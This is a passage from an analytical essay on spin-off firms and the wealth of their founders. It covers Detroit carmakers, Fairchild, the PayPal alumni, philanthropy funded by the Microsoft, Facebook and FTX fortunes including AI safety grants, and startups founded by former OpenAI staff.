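The car data support Klepper best. Detroit firms were 32% less likely than others to close in a given year, but once he accounted for their origins, only the spin-offs had this advantage. It came mostly from spin-offs that started large and whose founders had left leading firms.

The evidence on chips is weaker. Klepper could identify parent firms consistently only for companies whose sales were high enough to appear in a consultancy's annual list, so the spin-offs he found so likely to survive had already done well. He acknowledges this bias and argues that it should be about the same in every region.

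Good firms also hire able people, who might have founded good companies wherever they had worked. But spin-offs' products suggest that their founders learned something specific from their former employers. Fairchild had pioneered the monolithic chip, which has its whole circuit on one piece of silicon. Of the firms that began making integrated circuits in Silicon Valley, 92% started with monolithic chips, compared with 47% elsewhere. General ability would not explain this choice, although engineers who already believed in monolithic chips had good reason to apply to Fairchild.

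### Location and non-compete law

The older explanation for such clusters is that neighbouring firms benefit from shared suppliers, skilled workers and ideas. That should have helped every kind of firm in Detroit, but Klepper found no advantage for firms that were not spin-offs. High local wages and rents might have cancelled their gains, but it is unclear why the spin-offs would have escaped those costs. *Scaling Production*, a later re-examination of Detroit's rise, criticises Klepper's account and describes it as resting mainly on how long firms survived. Survival is an imperfect measure of success because a small workshop can outlast a large factory.

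Inheritance cannot explain everything either. In Klepper's model, equally good firms should produce spin-offs at the same rate everywhere, but the rate was much higher in both clusters than elsewhere. Texas Instruments in Dallas shared credit for inventing the integrated circuit and always had a larger market share than Fairchild, yet it produced only 3 spin-offs big enough for the consultancy's list, compared with Fairchild's 14. Klepper thinks quarrels may be part of the reason. Outsiders who knew little about the industry controlled the finances of both Fairchild and Olds, and people left to pursue ideas their managers had rejected.

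Another possible reason is that leaving a firm was easier in California. In an influential 1994 book, the political scientist AnnaLee Saxenian compared Silicon Valley with Boston's Route 128 technology district. She found that Silicon Valley firms tried suing employees who left, gained little and came to accept high turnover. Data General, a leading Route 128 firm, "repeatedly sued competitors and former employees", she wrote (quoted in *Noncompete-clause tyranny*, Providence Business News). Saxenian attributed the difference to culture. *The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts* (Gilson, 1999) argued that the law may have shaped the culture, since Massachusetts courts enforced non-competes and California's did not.

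California's ban on non-competes dates from the 19th century and does not seem to have come from any reasoned debate about innovation, according to Stanford Law School. This supports Gilson's argument, because it means legislators did not adopt the ban in response to a boom in start-ups. Michigan also banned non-competes for most of the 20th century.

But Los Angeles had the same law on non-competes as Silicon Valley. In the late 1950s, Los Angeles had about 15% of the country's transistor makers and Silicon Valley had no more than 8%, yet Los Angeles fell behind. The Cato Institute cites a finding that a man in California's computer industry was 56% more likely to change jobs in a given month than the average Californian. Since the same law covered both, something about the industry must also have encouraged people to move. The law is best understood as a condition that let Fairchild's staff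 use what they had learned, which fits with what Stuart and Sorenson found in biotechnology, but it does not explain why they had so much knowledge to use.

### What PayPal's owners received

Peter Thiel and Max Levchin started PayPal in late 1998 as Confinity. In March 2000 it merged with X.com, Elon Musk's online bank. PayPal went public in February 2002, and in July it accepted eBay's takeover offer of $1.5 billion in eBay stock. PayPal's *S-1*, filed shortly before the offer, lists the main owners. The values below use PayPal's closing price of $21.61 on the day it accepted the offer.

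| Holder | Role | Shares, May 2002 | Stake | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | Former chief executive | 7.11 million | 11.7% | $154 million |
| Sequoia Capital | Investor | 5.34 million | 8.8% | $115 million |
| Peter Thiel | Chief executive | 2.78 million | 4.6% | $60 million |
| Max Levchin | Chief technology officer | 1.74 million | 2.9% | $38 million |
| Reid Hoffman | Executive | 0.38 million | 0.6% | $8 million |
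| David Sacks | Executive | 0.38 million | 0.6% | $8 million |
| Roelof Botha | Chief financial officer | 0.12 million | 0.2% | $2.5 million |

These figures are before tax and include some unvested shares. The Los Angeles Times' *Online Payment Service Lives Out Dot-Com Dream* (2002), using different ownership data, put Musk's proceeds at $167 million and Thiel and Levchin's combined proceeds at $111 million.

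Some of them had cash even earlier, in July 2001, when PayPal lent Hoffman $500,000 and Sacks $450,000 against their shares. It then bought some of those shares, much as a company does in a tender offer today. eBay's *Stockholders Agreement* (2002) let Thiel, Levchin, Musk, Hoffman and Sacks sell up to half of their eBay shares in the first 30 days after the takeover closed, and the rest after that.

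### What they founded and funded

Thiel resigned on the day the deal closed, and most of the key staff followed. Five years later, O'Brien (2007) found in *The PayPal Mafia* that they were running or backing dozens of businesses, which Thiel and Levchin estimated were worth roughly $30 billion in total. Hoffman had started the professional network LinkedIn. Jeremy Stoppelman and Russel Simmons had started Yelp, which publishes reviews of local businesses. Chad Hurley, Steve Chen and Jawed Karim had founded YouTube and sold it to Google for $1.65 billion. Musk was running the rocket company SpaceX and chairing the carmaker Tesla.

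Former PayPal staff also funded one another. Levchin put the first $1 million into Yelp. Botha had become a partner at Sequoia, the firm that Valentine started, and made the first venture investment in YouTube. In 2005 Thiel, Luke Nosek and Ken Howery, all from PayPal, started the venture firm Founders Fund. It put the first $1.5 million into Sacks's genealogy site, Geni, where 5 of the 29 employees came from PayPal.

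Most of these deals hardly required PayPal wealth. In 2004, Thiel bought about 10% of Facebook for $500,000, less than 1% of what his PayPal shares had been worth. Thousands of people in California could have afforded that, but few of them heard about Facebook in time and were willing to back a student's website so soon after the dot-com crash. Botha invested Sequoia's clients' money in YouTube, so the deal depended on his contacts and judgement rather than his own $2.5 million.

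SpaceX is the exception. Musk put $100 million of his own money into it when few venture investors would have funded a newcomer to build rockets. Without the PayPal sale, he would have had to find most of it elsewhere or start with a much cheaper project.

### Friends who hired friends

Thiel told O'Brien that he and Levchin had recruited "in concentric circles", starting with Thiel's friends from Stanford and Levchin's from the University of Illinois. They wanted competitive people who were good at mathematics and worked all the time, and they avoided anyone with a business degree. Levchin said all of this was "about self-selecting for people just like you", and he recalls rejecting a candidate who said he liked basketball.

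PayPal is a strong case for selection as an explanation of its former staff's later success. Its founders deliberately gathered ambitious people who already knew and trusted one another, and such people might well have started companies and invested together without working there. Musk had sold his first company, Zip2, for more than $300 million before he became involved with PayPal.

Some evidence suggests that working at PayPal also influenced its staff. Hurley arrived from Pennsylvania with an art degree and thought of building a successful company as something other people did. He says that watching Thiel and Levchin turn ideas into a business gave him the confidence to try it himself. O'Brien also writes that staff who did not share Thiel's distrust of authority when they joined had acquired it by the time they left. Both accounts date from after the company's sale, when former staff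 had good reason to remember it fondly.

A fair test of PayPal's effect would compare its first employees with their friends who graduated from Stanford or Illinois in the same years but went to work elsewhere. The comparison would still overstate the effect if the most ambitious people in each group of friends were the ones who joined PayPal.

X.com's staff offer another comparison, because they joined PayPal through the merger without passing Thiel and Levchin's tests. They included Stoppelman and, in a sense, Musk, which suggests that the circle of friends was not the only source of founders. But Stoppelman says most of his X.com colleagues soon quit or lost their jobs. A researcher making this comparison would have to track down all of them, including those nobody has written about since.

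### The trouble with studying famous successes

TechRepublic's *How the 'PayPal Mafia' redefined success in Silicon Valley* credits PayPal's former staff with seven companies worth over $1 billion, compared with about two for former Google staff. Because PayPal had a hundredth as many people, the article calculates that PayPal's success rate was 350 times Google's. Journalists write about PayPal's former staff because so many of them succeeded, and nobody would have made this calculation for a payments company whose staff went on to ordinary jobs.

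If 1,000 start-ups had equally able staff, and their former employees founded an average of one billion-dollar company per start-up, about four of the start-ups would have five or more by chance alone. An observer who studied only those four would find something special in how they hired or ran meetings, even though they were no different from the rest. Seven successes would be harder to attribute to luck, since there is only about an 8% chance that any of the 1,000 would reach that number. Successes at real companies are more concentrated than chance alone would produce, however, because former colleagues fund each other and all benefit from the same boom.

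O'Brien's article avoids part of this problem because he wrote it in 2007, before anyone knew how most of the ventures would turn out. He called Levchin's photo-sharing site, Slide, one of the hottest companies on the web. Google bought it in 2010 and closed it a year later. SpaceX had not yet reached orbit when the article appeared, but it was worth nearly $1.8 trillion when it listed, according to The Next Web.

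Klepper's study of car companies included the ones that failed, so he could see that most car makers produced no spin-offs and that spin-offs from ordinary firms outside Detroit were unremarkable. Nobody has a similar list of every payments start-up of 1999 and what its staff did next. The Fairchild and Detroit evidence can therefore support a general claim about good firms and their spin-offs, while PayPal is better treated as an example.

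### Long waits and a few large winners

Thirteen years passed between Fairchild's payout and the founding of Kleiner Perkins and Sequoia. PayPal's former staff moved faster, but their returns still took a long time. Thiel waited eight years before selling most of his Facebook shares in 2012 for roughly $1 billion, according to Fortune (2019). Founders Fund first invested in SpaceX in 2008, putting in $20 million, according to Fortune (2026), and the company did not list until June 2026. If Anthropic's staff follow a similar timetable, the results of their 2027 investments will become clear in the late 2030s or the 2040s.

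The gains were concentrated among a few people. PayPal had 737 stockholders in 2002, and Musk, Thiel and Levchin owned 19% of the shares. Later investments widened the gap. The Next Web reports that Founders Fund invested a total of about $600 million in SpaceX and that its stake was worth more than $50 billion at the listing price. The number of former employees who become investors would therefore be a poor measure of their effect on venture funding, since a handful of them hold most of the money they can reinvest.

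Founders Fund's first investment in SpaceX also depended on both cash and contacts. SpaceX had nearly run out of money in 2008, and the fund had money ready. Its partners knew Musk from PayPal and had seen him run it until 2000, when Thiel and Levchin helped to remove him as chief executive. Scott Nolan, an early SpaceX employee who is now a partner at the fund, said in Axios' *Founders Fund partner talks SpaceX* (2026) that he would have made the same investment on the information available then. That is easier to say in hindsight, and another investor might have stepped in if Founders Fund had refused.

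## Philanthropy from the Microsoft, Facebook and FTX fortunes

The best-known PayPal fortunes went mainly into new companies. Fortunes made at Microsoft, Facebook and the cryptocurrency exchange FTX also paid for very large charitable programmes, and money from Facebook and FTX helped start today's AI companies. The main donors differed in how soon they began to give and whether they had a cause before they became rich.

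### Microsoft

Microsoft went public in March 1986. Its co-founder, Bill Gates, set up his first foundation in 1994, and his father ran it. In 1997 Gates started a second foundation, which put computers in public libraries, a cause close to his business. He and his wife Melinda merged the two in 2000 into what became the Gates Foundation, with an endowment of more than $20 billion.

Bill Gates became interested in global health after he had made his fortune. In a 2007 speech at Harvard, he said he had left the university with no real awareness of how unequal the world was. Years later, he and his wife, Melinda, read an article about diseases that killed children in poor countries, including one, rotavirus, that he had never heard of. His mother had long pressed him to do more for others, so he might have become a donor whatever he did for a living. His Microsoft fortune allowed him to give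 enormous sums, but it doesn't explain why he chose to fund vaccines.

In 2025 Bill Gates announced that his foundation would spend about $200 billion more and close in 2045. *How America's Most Generous Philanthropists Are Giving Big* (Sakaue, Lewis-LaMonica and colleagues, 2024) found that only one of the 50 largest US foundations, the Gates Foundation, had publicly committed to spending everything, compared with four in 2013. The brain research institute that Microsoft's other founder, Paul Allen, started in Seattle in 2003 has continued since his death in 2018.

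Microsoft also made many of its employees rich. The Seattle economist Richard Conway estimated that about 10,000 of them had become millionaires by 2000. Some joined Social Venture Partners, a group that started in Seattle in 1997. Each partner put about $5,000 a year into a common fund, helped choose local charities to support, and then did unpaid work for them, such as accounting and marketing. The group now has affiliates in dozens of cities.

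Its founder, Paul Brainerd, had never worked at Microsoft. He made his money from Aldus, another Seattle software company, which merged with Adobe in 1994. Former Microsoft executives such as Scott Oki and Ida Cole were among the early partners, so Microsoft fortunes helped fund an idea that came from outside the company. The members had chosen to join a giving club, so they are a poor guide to what the typical Microsoft millionaire did.

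### From Good Ventures to Coefficient Giving

Dustin Moskovitz co-founded Facebook in 2004 and left in 2008 to start Asana, a software company. Newsio recounts that in 2010 he signed the Giving Pledge, a promise by very rich people to give away most of their fortunes. He and Cari Tuna, a former journalist whom he later married, launched their foundation, Good Ventures, in 2011. Facebook went public the following year, in May 2012, whereas Gates had started his philanthropy eight years after Microsoft went public.

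Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna had their Facebook fortune before they chose which causes to fund. The Chronicle of Philanthropy says the couple started a research organisation to find the best opportunities to help others. They partnered with GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld had founded in 2007. The joint project, Open Philanthropy, became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). It took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

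Coefficient Giving's staff compare causes by how many individuals a problem affects and how badly, how little money it already attracts, and how much more money would help. This approach is close to how effective altruists reason, and it led the staff to malaria, farm animals, housing and AI. Karnofsky and his colleagues had worked out much of it before they met a billionaire, so the advisers changed where this fortune went. The donors still make the final decisions. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) explains that Good Ventures sometimes declines grants the staff think outstanding, and that some conservative groups working on AI policy may not suit Good Ventures.

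Open Philanthropy began funding AI safety in 2015, when very few other donors took the subject seriously. The share of its money going to AI has since risen steeply.

| Period | All causes | AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 to about 2024 | About $2.8 billion | About $336 million (12%) |
| 2025 | More than $1 billion | About $400 million (up to 40%) |
| 2026, expected | Not known | About $1 billion |

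The figures in the first row come from a forum analysis that Longterm Wiki quotes. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) gives the total for 2025. The AI figures for 2025 and 2026 are best guesses from the *AI safety funder bulletin*, which leaves out grants that Coefficient has not published and may include some for other catastrophic risks. One well-documented part of the rise is spending on technical safety research, which went from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025.

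Totals over the whole period are harder to reconcile. Coefficient Giving (2025) put the couple's giving through the organisation at over $4 billion by November 2025. A year later Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, put the organisation's total since 2014 at more than $8 billion. Other donors' money came to just over $200 million in 2025, so it explains only a small part of the difference. The later total may include commitments Coefficient has not yet paid.

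AI wealth has affected at least one philanthropic commitment before most of that wealth can be spent. In December 2025 Coefficient Giving promised $175 million for charities that GiveWell recommends. In July 2026 it raised this to $1 billion, explaining that it expected other donors to give large sums to such work in future. If those donors don't appear, the charities will have expanded on a single year's funding.

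### The 2017 grant to OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy awarded OpenAI, then a small nonprofit laboratory, $30 million over three years. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*, cited in *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, estimated that year that worldwide spending on AI safety was about $9 million a year, slightly less than the grant's $10 million a year.

Open Philanthropy got no shares in return for its grant. Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversaw its work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) argues that if someone built transformative AI within about 20 years, OpenAI would probably matter far more than any group that only studied the risks. It adds that a funder close to OpenAI could encourage safety research there and make the subject respectable among leading researchers. Open Philanthropy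 expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than from what OpenAI did with the money.

Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, viewed the same deal less favourably. He argued that OpenAI had other donors and hardly needed the money, so its benefit from the grant was the approval of a funder known for caring about safety. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined.

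The board seat's effect is difficult to establish. Open Philanthropy planned to ask whether the partnership had led to "concrete differences in OpenAI's activities". In a later forum discussion, *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a commenter credited Karnofsky with getting OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance, but added that a single director's influence is hard to prove. The commenter also rejected the idea that OpenAI might not have existed without the grant. That seems right, since OpenAI's founders had announced $1 billion in pledges in 2015, more than a year before the grant.

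Karnofsky left the board in 2021. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined it that year, and in November 2023 she was one of four directors who voted to dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive. Altman returned within five days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. Directors with a background in safety philanthropy could therefore remove him, but they could not keep him out when employees who held shares wanted him back.

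The people involved knew one another before the grant. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, researchers at OpenAI, were advising Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The siblings later co-founded Anthropic, where Karnofsky now works. So when staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Open Philanthropy hold similar views on AI risk, much of that similarity predates the money that passed between them.

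Open Philanthropy also paid to train people who went on to work at AI companies. In 2019 it gave $250,000 to a students' side project that became MATS, a research training programme whose first cohort had five fellows. MATS now takes around 100 at a time and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety, some of them at the largest companies. It admits only 4–7% of applicants, who are already interested in the field, so many alumni might have entered it without the programme. Comparing them with applicants who were narrowly rejected would be a fair way to measure its effect.

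### Early investors in Anthropic

Anthropic raised $124 million in its first large funding round, in 2021. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led the round, and Anthropic listed Moskovitz, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research among the other investors. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, led the next round, which raised $580 million in April 2022. According to Anthropic, Tallinn and the Center also took part in that round, as did two of Bankman-Fried's senior colleagues, Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh.

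Fortune (2025) reported that FTX invested $500 million in Anthropic, about 70% of what the company raised in the two rounds together. ChatGPT had not been released yet, and Google and Amazon did not invest until 2023. Other investors might have stepped in, because Anthropic's founders had led some of OpenAI's most successful work, but those investors would probably have put in less or asked for more control. People who worried about AI risk had an unusual reason to fund a company that promised to take it seriously.

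Only some of this money was charitable. Tallinn and Moskovitz were large donors but invested as private individuals. The Center for Emerging Risk Research, now called Macroscopic, is a Swiss nonprofit, so its stake is a charitable asset. Macroscopic gave about $30 million to AI safety in 2025 and plans to give $100 million in 2026, according to the bulletin. The rise in Anthropic's value may explain part of that increase, although Macroscopic has other investments. A spokesperson told The New York Times that Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic shares into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally.

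Moskovitz's Facebook fortune and Tallinn's Skype fortune helped to pay for Anthropic's first computers and staff. Anthropic's shares then made its founders and employees rich, and many of them now plan to give to the causes that Moskovitz and Tallinn were already funding. OpenAI also started on donations, and the nonprofit that received them now owns a large part of a company worth more than $1 trillion. This makes it hard to separate the effect of AI companies on philanthropy from the role philanthropy played in creating them.

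Tallinn took up the subject after making his fortune from Skype and well before Anthropic existed. He invested early in DeepMind and co-founded a Cambridge research centre on existential risk in 2012. Since 2019 he has funded the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gave about $35 million in 2025. Although he owns shares in an AI company, he funds efforts to restrain the industry, and his priorities for the fund include speed limits and off-switches for AI.

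### FTX and the Future Fund

As a student in 2012, Bankman-Fried met William MacAskill, one of the founders of effective altruism, who suggested that he could do more for animals by taking a well-paid job and donating than by working for a charity. He became a trader and gave away about half his salary. He opened FTX in 2019, and within three years Forbes estimated his wealth at more than $20 billion. Nearly all of it was on paper, because FTX was never listed on a stock exchange or sold.

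The FTX Foundation launched the Future Fund in February 2022 to improve humanity's long-term prospects, with AI safety and pandemic prevention among its main interests. It planned to give at least $100 million that year, and possibly up to $1 billion. Its small staff came from the effective altruism movement, and to move faster they gave dozens of outside experts their own grantmaking budgets. By September the fund had committed about $160 million.

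Bankman-Fried had secretly lent customers' deposits to his own trading firm. When customers rushed to withdraw their money in November 2022, FTX could not pay and filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. The Future Fund's staff had resigned the day before, warning that the fund would probably fail to honour many of its grants. A court later sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison for fraud.

Grantees could lose both the money they had been promised and the money they had already received. Suppose the fund had promised a charity $600,000 over two years and paid the first $200,000 in August, and the charity then hired two researchers. In November the charity loses the $400,000 still to come, and then the bankruptcy estate, which collects what is left for creditors, asks for the $200,000 back. US law allows this when an insolvent company has given money away, even if the recipient knew nothing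 of the fraud and has already spent the money.

Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed several of the movement's main organisations, agreed to repay $26.8 million, everything it had received from FTX and its affiliates in 2022. The Alignment Research Center, an AI safety group, chose to return its $1.25 million, saying the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors. Smaller grantees had to find other funders or stop work. Open Philanthropy invited them to apply for grants, which left the field even more dependent on one couple.

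The estate also sold FTX's Anthropic shares, most of them for $884 million in early 2024 and the rest a few months later for about $450 million. The total was more than twice what FTX had paid, and the money went to repay customers. Even if new share issues had shrunk the stake to 2% of Anthropic, it would have been worth $30 billion at the listing in November 2026.

Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, told Pollard that effective altruists have since learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. In Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*, the biosecurity researcher Jeff Kaufman argues that because Anthropic's staff earned their shares lawfully, charities could keep what they had already received even if the industry collapsed. But charities could still lose money that donors had only promised, and one that hired staff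 based on a pledge might have to lay them off.

### Whether the cause came first

| | Bill Gates | Moskovitz and Tuna | Sam Bankman-Fried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of wealth | Microsoft | Facebook | FTX |
| Liquidity event | Listing, 1986 | Listing, 2012 | None |
| First foundation or large fund | 1994 | 2011 | Future Fund, 2022 |
| Who chose the causes | The couple, with family and staff | Research staff, with the donors' consent | Staff and outside experts from his own movement |
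| Did the cause come before the fortune? | No | No | Yes |
| What remains | A foundation due to close in 2045 | An organisation that now also advises other donors | Projects that found new funders |

Bankman-Fried gave away large sums sooner after getting rich than the others did, as one would expect of someone who had made money in order to donate it. But much of what he gave belonged to other people, which made it easier to give quickly. Moskovitz and Tuna also started early, though they hadn't settled on a cause. David Callahan, the editor of Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer that Moskovitz and Mark Zuckerberg changed what people expect of technology founders, who had seldom turned to charity until long after their companies went public. Three donors from different decades are too few to show whether founders give sooner because they already have a cause or because expectations have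 changed.

The order matters more for what donors fund. FTX's money went where effective altruists already wanted it to go, so the fortune affected little besides the amount. Gates and Moskovitz were open to persuasion, and an article and two charity researchers greatly influenced where billions of dollars went. Anthropic staff who joined because of AI risk probably resemble Bankman-Fried in this respect, though not in how they made their money. Advisers will have more effect on those who just wanted an interesting job.

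### How much the very rich give

Most very rich people give their money away slowly. Sakaue and colleagues estimate that American families with more than $500 million gave 1.2–1.3% of their assets to charity in 2023. By comparison, the S&P 500 share index had returned an average of over 9% a year for two decades. Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, gave a similar figure for giving, 1–1.5% a year, in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, a debate held in July 2026. He cited Sakaue's work alongside it, so the two figures may rest partly on the same evidence.

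At these rates a fortune outgrows its owner's giving. If wealth earns a return *r* and the owner gives away a share *g* each year, then:

next year's wealth = this year's wealth × (1 + *r* − *g*)

A donor with $100 million who earns 9% a year and gives away 1.25% of her fortune each year will have given about $18 million after ten years and will own $211 million. If she gives 10% a year instead, she will have given about $96 million and will still own $90 million. She would have to give 9% a year to keep her fortune from growing.

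Even famous donors struggle to give as fast as their wealth grows. The 25 Americans whom Forbes ranked as the most generous in 2024 had together given away 16% of their current wealth, and three of them had given more than half. Yet 60% had signalled that they meant to give all or nearly all of it. This measure makes people whose shares have soared look less generous, because a gift that was a fifth of someone's wealth when she made it becomes a tenth once the rest has more than doubled. According to Coefficient Giving, three-quarters of the wealthiest American billionaires have given less than 5%.

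Reich compared his 1–1.5% figure with forecasts that AI donors will spend about 10% a year. The comparison is a little unfair, because his figure is a share of everything rich people own, while the forecasts concern money already set aside for charity, which is spent faster. Private foundations must spend roughly 5% a year, and Sakaue and colleagues cite a median payout rate of 9% for donor-advised funds. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving and debated Reich, put the average for these funds at around 20%.

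Reich replied that an average can hide many idle accounts. If two of ten equal accounts pay out everything and eight pay nothing, the average is 20%. He also pointed out that sponsors earn fees on whatever stays invested, which gives them a reason not to hurry donors. New AI donors are mostly young and busy, and he expects many to put money in such accounts while they decide what to support.

Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy at the Urban Institute, nevertheless sees reasons to expect AI donors to give more quickly. Pollard recounts that late 19th-century industrialists such as Rockefeller and Carnegie built lasting institutions to address the root causes of social problems, and that technology donors around 2000 added the use of data and a willingness to take risks. Soskis thinks people who made their money from AI have a sense of both "extreme peril" and "really transformative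 promise", which should make them feel more urgency than either earlier group. He is cautious about how far this will go, since few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

Reich, despite his doubts, argued similarly that someone who expects AI to bring general abundance within 10 or 20 years should think charity will do more good before then than after. The same expectation is also a reason to wait, because it implies that shares in AI companies are still cheap. Transformer reported that would-be buyers were struggling to find Anthropic employees willing to sell. An employee who thinks her shares will double next year would expect to buy twice as many bed nets by waiting to sell. If she wants to fund safety research, waiting could do more harm than good, because the systems she worries about may be built before she donates.

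## Former OpenAI staff as founders and investors

Former OpenAI staff have founded one company worth more than $1 trillion and at least three others that investors have valued at $20 billion or more. The table shows the best-known cases as of early December 2026.

| Company | Founders from OpenAI | Left OpenAI | Money raised | Latest known valuation | Present state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Dario and Daniela Amodei and colleagues | 2020–21 | $81.3 billion in its listing, after at least $30 billion privately | About $1.75 trillion (November 2026) | Listed; makes Claude |
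| Thinking Machines Lab | Mira Murati and colleagues | 2024 | About $2 billion in 2025; now raising $5 billion | $40 billion before the new money (November 2026) | Released its first model in July 2026 |
| Safe Superintelligence (SSI) | Ilya Sutskever, Daniel Levy | 2024 | About $7 billion, plus a reported $5 billion from Nvidia | $32 billion (April 2025) | No product by August 2026 |
| Perplexity | Aravind Srinivas | 2022 | $200 million in one recent round | $20 billion (by February 2026) | Runs an AI search engine |
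| Periodic Labs | Liam Fedus | 2025 | $300 million in its first round | Not published | Develops AI for materials science |
| Adept | David Luan | 2020 | $350 million in its last round | Over $1 billion (2023) | Amazon hired its founders in 2024 |
| Covariant | Pieter Abbeel, Peter Chen, Rocky Duan | 2017 | About $220 million | Not published | Amazon hired its founders in 2024 |

Anthropic's valuation is from the end of its first day of trading, as reported in ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). CBS News reported that the listing raised $81.3 billion, from 980 million shares sold at $83 each. Anthropic's own total of $93.5 billion includes another 147 million shares. The amounts for Perplexity and Periodic Labs come from *OpenAI Alumni Launch 15+ AI Startups, Creating New Silicon Valley Network* (2026), and those for Adept come from *The OpenAI mafia*, a list of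 18 start-ups.

Reports differ on how much SSI has raised. It announced $1 billion in funding in September 2024. IT之家's *英伟达投资OpenAI联合创始人苏茨克维AI实验室SSI* (2026) puts its next round, in April 2025, at $2 billion, while PYMNTS's *Former OpenAI Employees Launch Their Own Startups* puts it at $6 billion. 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注* (2026) cites a total of $7 billion from the data company PitchBook, which is consistent with the larger figure.

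The valuations in the table add up to about $1.84 trillion, with Anthropic accounting for 95% of that and the other companies for about $93 billion. The table leaves out xAI because Elon Musk co-founded and donated to OpenAI but was never on its staff. Keenable's *51 startups by frontier-lab alumni have raised $10M+* (2026) adds up money raised instead of valuations, and also covers founders from Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and other AI companies. Its total was about $74 billion by September 2026. Anthropic raised $30 billion in a single round that February, so any such total depends heavily on whether it includes Anthropic.

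### How Anthropic began

Dario Amodei, who led research at OpenAI, left at the end of 2020. His sister Daniela, who oversaw safety and policy there, left too, along with colleagues including Tom Brown, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish, Jack Clark and Chris Olah. They started Anthropic in early 2021.

Several of them had just built GPT-3, the largest language model of its time. Kaplan and McCandlish had also led research showing that such models improve predictably as developers add computing power and data. Very few people outside OpenAI and Google had trained a model that large, and the group could hardly have learned how without an employer that paid for the computers, so OpenAI greatly influenced what they knew.

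OpenAI's influence on what Anthropic's founders believed is less certain. Dario Amodei and Olah co-wrote a paper on practical problems in AI safety while working at Google in 2016, two years before Olah joined OpenAI. Amodei has since said that arguing with someone else's vision is unproductive, and that it is better to leave with people you trust and pursue your own. The founders would probably have cared about AI safety wherever they worked, but OpenAI brought the group together, and they came to disagree with its vision.

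### Raising money before there is a product

Investors valued SSI at $5 billion when it was three months old and had ten employees, no revenue and no plans to sell anything soon. Investors in such a company have no customers or financial results to examine, so they judge the founders, and a founder's last employer is among the easiest things to check.

Suppose 1,000 people are trying to raise money for AI companies, and only 20 of them could build a leading model. Eight of those 20 held senior research posts at OpenAI, as did 20 of the other 980. An investor who backs any former senior OpenAI researcher has an 8 in 28 chance, or 29%, of picking someone who could build a leading model, compared with 12 in 972, or about 1%, for everyone else. The investor is right to favour the former OpenAI researchers, even though most of them will fail and the 12 capable founders without that background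 will struggle to get a meeting.

A small chance of success can justify a high price if the prize is big enough. Leaving aside later share issues and the time investors must wait:

valuation = chance of success × value if successful

In the spring of 2025 investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion. That July, investors agreed to a $12 billion valuation for Thinking Machines, a price that could be justified by a 4% chance of it becoming as valuable as OpenAI. By November 2026 OpenAI's reported valuation was $1.25 trillion. A price of $40 billion for Thinking Machines, more than triple the 2025 figure, then implied a slightly lower chance of 3.2%.

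M.G. Siegler, a technology writer, thinks these companies' valuations rest on little beyond "name and team and space" and that OpenAI's own valuation anchors them. "As it continues to rise, so must the satellites," Siegler writes. Siegler was a partner for over a decade at GV, Google's venture arm, which has invested in Thinking Machines. The figures fit this account, but they would look much the same if investors had become keener on all AI companies.

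### Skill, signal or scarcity

Investors may be paying for skill. Sutskever helped build AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that began the current period of AI research, and was later OpenAI's chief scientist, so he might well make another breakthrough. Investors may instead be relying on the OpenAI name as a signal, as in the example of the 1,000 founders, because they cannot judge the research. They may also be competing for scarce expertise. If only a few hundred people know how to train the largest models, the price of a company that employs ten of them depends on what rival bidders would pay.

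Senior leavers from OpenAI have raised more than junior ones. Sutskever and Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, each raised $1 billion or more in their first rounds, while Fedus, a vice-president of research, raised $300 million with a co-founder from Google DeepMind. Kevin Weil, a former chief product officer, was seeking a valuation of at least $750 million for an AI science company in August 2026 (Sunil, 2026, *Former OpenAI chief product officer seeks a valuation*). Investors evidently consider what a person did at OpenAI, not only that they worked there, although a senior job title is also a signal.

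Founders from other leading AI companies have also raised large sums. Mirendil, whose chief executive co-led a research team at Google DeepMind, raised $200 million in June 2026 and another $1 billion five months later (Rojas, 2026, *Mirendil raises $1 billion Series A five months after launch*). Jeff Dean, Google's former chief scientist, has raised $1.2 billion for Discovery Loop (AIAIAI.FYI, *Startups*). These sums are close to what SSI raised in its first round, so experience at another leading AI company seems to help founders raise money about as much as experience at OpenAI does.

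Some founders have managed without either. Researchers from Stanford and the brain-implant company Neuralink started Flapping Airplanes, a lab trying to train AI with much less data. In October 2026 it raised $1 billion at a valuation of $6 billion, four times its January valuation (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B*). It had a couple of dozen staff and nothing to sell. OpenAI's name therefore doesn't account for everything its former staff have raised, since the boom is also enriching founders with no ties to OpenAI. But all of these rounds came after the first ones by SSI and Thinking Machines, which may have made investors more willing to accept such prices.

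### The departures from Thinking Machines

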